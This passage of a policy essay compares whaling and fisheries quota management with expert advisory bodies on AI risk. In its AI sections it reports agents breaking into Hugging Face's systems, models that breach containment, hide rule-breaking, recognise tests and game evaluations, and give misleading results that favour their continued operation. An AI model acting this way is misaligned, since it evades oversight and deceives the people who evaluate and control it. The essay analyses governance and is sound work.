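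The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in January 2024. It held that the deadline applies "strictly and without exception" to the stocks that boats set out to catch under the plan for Europe's western waters, but that ministers have discretion over fish caught only by accident. The judges reasoned that, because boats must land what they catch, a zero limit for cod could close a healthy haddock fishery as soon as cod appeared in the nets. Fishers call cod a "choke species" in that situation.

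The ministers' case was stronger than a comparison with ICES's advice of zero catch suggests. ICES had estimated that boats would accidentally catch 1,279 tonnes of cod west of Scotland, and ministers set the limit for that stock at the estimate and the other limits below the corresponding estimates. To protect Celtic Sea cod, they also set the haddock limit at 10,859 tonnes, below the 16,671 tonnes ICES had advised. But the Irish court that referred the case had pointed out that the permitted catches were a significant share of the remaining cod and whiting.

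The judgment makes the duty for target stocks firmer than ministers had treated it. Enforcing it is difficult because a lawsuit takes longer than the year a catch limit lasts. The judges ruled on the 2020 limits in 2024. In June 2025 the General Court of the European Union (2025) rejected ClientEarth's complaint that ministers should have reviewed provisional limits for 2022, because final limits had long since replaced them.

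Those provisional limits came from a more promising rule. The trade agreement between Britain and the EU requires each to start the year with limits at the level ICES advises if they have not agreed on shared stocks by 20 December. Delay should therefore lead to the advised limits. At the whaling commission, delay favoured the whalers because the old limit of 15,000 units returned if a proposed cut failed. In 2021, however, Britain and the EU reached agreement a day late, and their negotiated limits replaced the provisional ones by the end of March, backdated to January. ClientEarth argued that even the provisional limits were above the advice.

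The western Mediterranean had a later deadline, 2025, and missed that too. Ministers largely carried the old fishing limits over into 2026, according to ClientEarth. The European Commission refused to support the compromise because it thought the permitted fishing effort broke the legal plan, according to its *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities 2026* (2025). The Commission has nevertheless kept the law itself, and its programme for 2027 contains no revision of the fisheries policy, according to Seas At Risk's *NGOs Welcome European Commission Decision to Stick With Common Fisheries Policy* (2026).

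### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets limits for bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Like the whaling commission, it lets members object. Its scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes for 2007, but it allowed 29,500, nearly twice as much. The scientists later estimated that the fleets had caught about 61,000 tonnes, four times the advised amount. Even a limit equal to the advice would have had little effect while boats could catch that much.

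In 2008 ICCAT had three outsiders review its performance. One was Jean-Jacques Maguire, the former CAFSAC chairman who had admitted to overconfidence about cod. *Performance review paper RFMO perspective ICCAT*, published later by the North Atlantic salmon commission (NASCO), reports that the reviewers called the handling of bluefin an "international disgrace". They recommended suspending the fishery until ICCAT's members obeyed their own rules.

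The members chose a gentler course. They cut the limit from 28,500 tonnes in 2008 to 22,000 in 2009 and planned 19,950 for 2010, according to EUbusiness. They also shortened the season for the large net boats and began reviewing each other's compliance.

Then Monaco proposed listing bluefin under the treaty on trade in endangered species. A listing would have banned international commercial trade in bluefin and cut the Mediterranean fleets off from Japan, which bought most of their best fish. In November 2009, four months before the vote, ICCAT lowered the 2010 limit again, to 13,500 tonnes. The treaty's members rejected the ban in March 2010, but ICCAT still kept the limit between 12,900 and 13,500 tonnes until 2014, and reported catches stayed within it.

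The threat probably explains the sudden extra cut, since nothing in the biology had changed in a year. It explains the later restraint less well, although a new proposal was always possible. By then the members also had inspections, catch documents that followed each fish to market, and fewer boats.

The eastern bluefin stock grew quickly, and ICCAT raised its catch limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020. Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar's *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (2016) found that management had improved, especially for eastern bluefin, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). The reviewers' new concern was bigeye.

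The recovery was partly luck, because unusually many of the bluefin born around 2003, before any of these reforms, survived and were reaching breeding age as catches fell. Lower limits could not have produced those fish, but fishing at the 2007 rate would have removed many of them. It is also uncertain how far the species has recovered. National Fisherman's *Atlantic tuna, swordfish and shark fisheries see mixed outlook* reports that the American government still does not officially say whether its bluefin stock is too small.

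### Agreeing on a formula first

Under a legal ceiling, scientists must still produce a new figure each time, and everyone with a stake in it can see what they stand to lose. A management procedure moves the argument earlier, to when the rule for calculating the figure is chosen.

Managers first set goals, such as a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock by a certain date without sharp changes in the catch. Scientists then build several computer models of the stock that all fit the past data but differ on unknowns, such as how fast the fish reproduce or how much catch went unreported. Next they write candidate formulas for setting the catch limit, using only data that will be available in practice. They run each formula through decades of simulated fishing in every model. For each simulated year, the computer generates a survey result with realistic errors, calculates the limit, removes the catch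 and simulates breeding among the remaining fish. Managers compare the results and adopt one formula, and only then feed in real data.

A simplified example, without survey errors, shows why the testing matters. Suppose a stock of 500,000 tonnes has a natural maximum of a million, and the present catch is 60,000 tonnes. The stock follows the same basic growth formula as the cod model of Schijns and colleagues, but nobody knows whether its maximum growth rate is 20% or 10% a year.

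| Rule for each year's limit | Stock after 30 years at 20% growth | Stock after 30 years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60,000 tonnes | None; gone in year 27 | None; gone in year 13 |
| Halve the limit if the survey halves | 407,000 tonnes | 124,000 tonnes and falling |
| Quarter the limit if the survey halves | 455,000 tonnes | 299,000 tonnes |

The second rule looks safe if the fish breed quickly, and its flaw shows only in the pessimistic version of the stock. The third protects the fish in both versions. Neither rule requires knowing the total number of fish, so a survey that always misses half of them does no harm. Both rules would still go wrong with a measure that increasingly overstates the stock as it shrinks, as trawlers' catch rates did for cod, so scientists should include that fault in the tests.

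Southern bluefin tuna has one of the longest records under a binding catch rule. In 2011, when the spawning stock was at about 5% of its original size, its commission adopted a formula for setting the catch limit, based on longline catch rates and aerial counts of young tuna. The commission chose the formula to give the stock a 70% chance of reaching 20% of its original size by 2035, and allowed the limit to change by no more than 3,000 tonnes at a time. Scientists estimated that the stock had reached 20% by 2020, 15 years early.

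The formula was only partly responsible for the stock's growth. The commission had cut the limit by a fifth in 2009, before it adopted the procedure, and good numbers of young fish also helped. Following the rule has been politically easy so far, because none of the limits it produced for the years up to 2026 was lower than the one before. Members did have to wait for growth to show up in the data before they took more. When the aerial survey ended, scientists had to design and test a new procedure, which the commission adopted in 2019.

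In 2022, ICCAT adopted a procedure for setting Atlantic bluefin catch limits. Delegates could see roughly what first limit each candidate procedure would give, but they could not know the later limits, which made it harder to choose a procedure for the tonnage it would allow.

### Pressure on the advice

When decision-makers can't exceed a recommended catch limit, people who want more fish have a reason to try to influence whoever sets it. *Avoiding Political Science* shows how quickly American industry noticed this. Based on observing the New England and Mid-Atlantic committees at work, the article predicts a difficult transition. It says it was fortunate for herring, red crab and spiny dogfish that the first year was only a trial. It describes all three fisheries as healthy, so its complaint is that binding scientific judgement could also reduce catches unnecessarily.

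The American scientists are not fully independent of the councils they advise, because each council appoints the members of the committee that sets its binding catch ceiling, much as the whaling governments chose their own scientists. A council can also legitimately raise the ceiling by accepting a higher risk of overfishing, but it must do so in public and the risk cannot exceed 50%.

Froese and colleagues' charge of bias is still disputed in Europe. ClientEarth's *Joint NGO response to the Commission consultation* makes a more specific criticism, faulting both the ICES advice and the requests that the EU and Britain send to ICES. A government that has promised to follow scientific advice can still influence that advice through what it requests. The law on western waters, for instance, calls for scientists to provide a range of acceptable fishing rates instead of a single rate. Managers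 can then choose the top of the range, as they did at DFO.

There is little evidence that binding rules have made scientists more optimistic. If they had, American assessments should have become more optimistic after 2011. The Gulf of Maine cod assessment did not follow this pattern. Its most optimistic figure dates from 2008, and scientists revised it sharply downward in the year the catch ceilings took full effect. Canada's cod advice was also too high for a decade, even though ministers were legally free to ignore it.

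## What the record predicts for AI expert bodies

Since 2023 governments have set up several expert bodies to advise them on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the leading AI companies have their own safety reviewers. Unlike American fisheries scientists, none of these experts can set a legal ceiling. The history of whaling and fisheries suggests several ways their advice might go wrong. These predictions are inferences, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are only an early test of them.

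| Body | Who chooses the experts | Agreement needed | Who holds the data | Can anyone disobey the advice? | If nobody acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | Broad consensus | Companies and researchers | No, the panel may not prescribe policy | Nothing happens |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate the advisers | None | Companies and researchers | No, the writers recommend no policies | Nothing happens |
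| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Majority of members for an alert | Companies, but the Commission can demand it | Yes, an alert concerns a particular model | The Commission closes the alert |
| British and American institutes | Their governments | None | Companies, which began sharing it voluntarily | Only if they advise against a release | The company can go ahead |
| Company reviewers | The company | The company decides | The company | Yes, if they advise against a release | The company's leaders can go ahead |

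### Two bodies that recommend nothing

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, disclose their conflicts of interest and summarise existing research on civilian AI. Their reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond. The panel has no power to demand information from companies, though the Assembly encouraged companies to support its work, as long as their contributions are public.

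Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining behind these terms in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they did not specify how the panel should set its own working rules.

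The *International AI Safety Report* is a separate project that began with a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could give only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

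### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel with more power. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission appoints up to 60 experts for two years at a time. They may not work for an AI provider. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The first 60 members took up their posts in June 2026.

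If a majority of its members agree, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, when it suspects that a model poses an identifiable risk across the EU or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and request changes to it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to take any of these steps, and it closes the alert if it decides not to.

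An alert is therefore specific enough for the AI Office to override it, but outsiders might not find out if it does. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre.

The panel's access to data is also narrow. The expert leading a task needs the backing of a third of the members to ask the AI Office to demand information from a company. The AI Office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the lead expert and the contributors, normally three people in all, may see the documents. The other 57 members might then have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence for it.

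### Government institutes and company reviewers

After the 2023 summit, Britain and the United States each set up an institute where government employees test AI models. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute examine new models before release, but neither institute began with the power to demand access to a model or forbid its release.

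Reviewers inside AI companies have the best access to the models and the least independence. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision. DFO similarly employed the cod scientists and managed the fishery, but an AI company also earns money from the models it releases. Outsiders will learn that its leaders overrode a reviewer only if someone makes the advice public.

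### Softened advice and lone dissenters

Experts are likely to soften advice that needs the consent of interested parties, as the whaling commission's scientists did in 1954. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) may be an example, since it represents a "broad consensus" of members who include technology company employees. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train the systems. Salvaggio argues that this blurs their responsibility, and that policies informed by the report will have the same flaw.

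This is weak evidence of softening. Salvaggio traces the wording to earlier definitions by the OECD and the EU and does not show that a company employee asked for it. Elsewhere, the report says harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment.

The panel's next publication goes against the prediction. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel published a brief on the incident in September. According to the press release, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), current training methods can leave agents with goals of their own, and such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Scientists who were softening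 their findings to suit the industry are unlikely to have written that. Oweke notes that such briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so there may also have been less time to tone this one down.

The *International AI Safety Report* is another useful comparison because its writers needed nobody's consent. They warned that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. The UN panel was at least as blunt in its consensus report, stating that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. But the two reports are not independent, because computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other.

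The whaling scientists recommended a higher catch limit than they believed in, but they were free to recommend a lower one. The UN panel is not allowed to recommend any limit, a restriction the governments set before its members had written anything. A government can therefore accept everything in the panel's reports, however frank they are about the danger, without changing what it does.

Another danger is that one appointed dissenter can block the advice. Slijper and the other Dutch scientists could not outvote their colleagues, but their doubts made it harder for the whaling committee to agree on a figure. The AI bodies are better protected because no member of the UN panel has to endorse every point in its report, and the EU panel decides on alerts by majority.

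However, that majority is of all the members, not only those who vote. With 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes. If only 40 members took part, 31 votes would be 78% of them, more than the three-quarters that the whaling commission required. Busy or absent members could therefore do more to stop an alert than a determined opponent. The panel can avoid this through its own rules, which may allow a "silence procedure" that counts members as agreeing unless they object in time.

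So far the dissent has come from a government. The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. When it approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" and criticised how the UN had chosen the experts, the Inquirer reports. The panel had no authority over AI, and it began work despite the objection, with two American members. The United States also declined to support the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which was still published.

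Neither text needed governments' approval. Oweke contrasts the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers, a process that has become increasingly difficult. He also warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may become irrelevant to them. The whaling record suggests that involving governments does not solve that problem. Governments chose the members of the Scientific Committee and promised in 1960 to follow the outside scientists' findings, but in 1963 they set a limit four times the estimated yield of fin whales.

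Too much agreement among the experts may be a greater risk than a lone dissenter. For years, CAFSAC presented a united view of the cod that was wrong. The European Commission lists Bengio as a member of the EU panel too. At least nine others on that list, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to write, advise on or review the *International AI Safety Report*. These experts look much like the epistemic communities that Haas described, and by Cross's account such a close network should be more persuasive. But if its members share a mistaken assumption, that assumption may appear in the work of all three bodies, and their agreement would make it look better supported than it is.

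### Relying on the companies' data

Advisers who depend on the regulated party's data are likely to err in its favour. The cod scientists used the trawlers' catch rates, although Shelton doubts that this did much to cause the collapse. The whaling scientists used catch reports that the Soviet Union had falsified.

AI experts depend on companies at least as heavily. The UN panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic", and companies carry out many safety assessments themselves, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. The EU can now demand information but has few people to check it. Its AI evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

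In November 2026 campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

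Relying on a company's data does not prove bias, and some companies have reported results that were bad for them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies have also published evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use their products in cyberattacks.

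The tests could be misleading even if every company is honest. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The UN Scientific Panel on AI adds that leading systems are becoming better at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Results from a safety test that models have learned to recognise could stay reassuring while the danger grows, just as trawlers' catch rates could stay high while the stock shrank.

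The evidence so far does not show whether AI companies tend to underestimate or overestimate the risks of their models. Researchers could test this with Finlayson's method for cod, by comparing each company's risk assessment at the time of release with a later outside assessment of the same model. If the errors were random, the outside assessors should find less risk than the company did about as often as they find more.

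### One number for many dangers

Regulators who rely on a single index may miss the worst risk. Under the blue whale unit, whalers could stay within the total limit while killing the last of the most valuable species. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by averaging a model's risk scores. In the invented example below, each score is out of ten and the regulator blocks any model with an average above 4.5.

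| Model | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 | Allowed |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | Blocked |

Model A passes although it is far more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Real models also have uneven abilities, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" because a system can excel at very difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

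The closest real equivalent to the unit is the EU's measure of training computation. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This measure leaves out techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to these techniques. Two models with the same training total could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

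Even so, the EU rule mostly avoids the whaling mistake. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties rather than using up a shared allowance, so a company cannot trade one danger against another. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and the panel can send an alert about such a model. The panel divides its own work by danger, with separate discussions of cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The whaling scientists similarly asked for separate limits for years before they got them.

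### Limits that cost little

The whaling commission made most of its cuts to the catch limit after fleets had failed to reach it. If AI follows the same pattern, companies and their governments will accept rules that require little more than the companies already do. The companies' safety frameworks partly fit this prediction, since each company chooses its own thresholds.

The EU's law is a partial exception, because it gave regulators the power to fine companies and block models while the industry was growing fast. But American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel's report, so much of the law's burden falls outside Europe. Similarly, the whaling ban of 1982 passed largely with the votes of countries that did no whaling. The UN report also estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest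 AI supercomputers, and the American government resists international rules more openly than any other. China, with 15%, voted for the UN panel, but it gave up little by doing so because the panel cannot limit anything.

A better counterexample is that leading AI developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds, according to the UN panel. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Such a restriction costs a company sales when it has plenty of customers, whereas most of the whaling cuts gave up whales that the fleets could no longer find. It is still weaker protection than a legal limit because the company can change its own threshold and competitors can ignore it.

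### Defaults and the right to leave

The default that applies when members disagree, and whether members can leave, may matter more than the quality of the advice. In the 1950s, when a cut to the whaling limit failed, the limit went back to the old 15,000 units. After 1982 the default limit was zero, so the whales were protected when members could not agree.

The EU's rules favour the company by default, because a model can stay on sale while the AI Office considers an alert from the panel, and it stays on sale if the office closes the alert. The two-week deadline limits delay somewhat, but if the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives.

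The law could reverse the default, so that a provider had to suspend a model unless the AI Office cleared it within two weeks. That would give the office a strong reason to answer quickly. It would also let 31 unelected experts interrupt a service that millions of people use, and a mistaken alert would be expensive. A narrower version could apply only to models not yet released.

The experts influenced what the regulator did in the first real case, which does not show the EU's default causing their advice to be ignored. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Its members then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment,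 whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no alert, so the experts apparently had this influence without needing one.

But the Commission risks little by asking questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the matter as the AI Act's first test. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The signatories of the November letter wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. A decision on any of those would be a much better test of whether the Commission will act against a powerful company.

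Companies have no objection procedure to exempt them from EU law, although they can withhold a model from Europe if they are willing to lose the customers there. But governments can stay out of an international body. The American vote against the UN panel did little harm because the panel has no power over anyone, but American opposition would matter far more to a body that set limits.

Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it and the United States opposes international regulation, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The United States has three-quarters of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers, so without it, either body could have excellent scientists and little effect on the most capable models. Giving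 the United States a right to object might persuade it to join, as a similar right did for the whaling countries in 1946, but the limits could then be no stricter than it would accept.

### Where the comparison fails

AI has no agreed quantity like a sustainable yield, and no AI body publishes a figure for how capable a model can safely be. The EU's computing threshold marks the models that need more scrutiny, but a model above it may be safe. Anyone can compare the whaling limit of 1963 with the scientists' estimate and see roughly how far the commission departed from the advice. An override of advice on AI will be harder to prove, so a minister will be able to deny it more easily. On the other hand, there is no single number for scientists to skew or for governments to bargain over.

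Scientists also agree less about AI than they did about whales. By 1963 even the Japanese scientists' estimates of the fin whale yield were below the limit the commission set. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The UN panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions on several questions, including how much AI increases the danger of engineered pandemics and how well existing rules work. In its September brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. A government that rejects one group's warning about AI may be siding with other competent scientists, which was hardly possible for the commission in 1963.

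Uncertainty was a good reason to catch fewer whales, because whalers could catch many of the survivors later. The argument is less simple for AI, because a delay may postpone benefits that people cannot recover, such as earlier detection of a patient's cancer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. But some of the harms from AI could be worse than a depleted stock. Antarctic blue whales began to recover after whaling stopped, whereas there may be no recovery from an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control.

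Harm from AI may not show up as a gradual decline. Whaling countries saw their catches fall for years, and the decline eventually forced them to hunt less. An AI model does not run out with use, so no similar limit would slow an AI company down. A serious failure could therefore come with little warning, though smaller incidents may still come first. The UN Scientific Panel on AI treats the Hugging Face breach as one such incident, and warns that stopping it does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable systems.

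The two cases also differ in who is harmed. A whaling company that depleted the whales destroyed its own future catch, and even in Clark's model a single owner sometimes has a reason to limit the catch. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people who neither own it nor use it. Fear of lawsuits or lost customers gives an AI company some reason for caution, but that reason may be weaker than an owner's interest in preserving a whale or fish stock.

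The heads of some AI companies have called for limits. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. Leaders who want limits may give their safety reviewers more support than cod scientists got from ministers who were protecting jobs.

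But whalers sometimes asked for limits too. In 1958 Britain's commissioner argued for protecting fin whales, and Britain then objected to the lower limit along with its competitors. Each whaling country could support restraint in general and still refuse to be the only one to hold back. Similarly, an AI company may sincerely want a limit on the whole industry, but its leaders' statements are a poor guide to what it would do if a regulator told it to withdraw a model while its competitors kept selling theirs.
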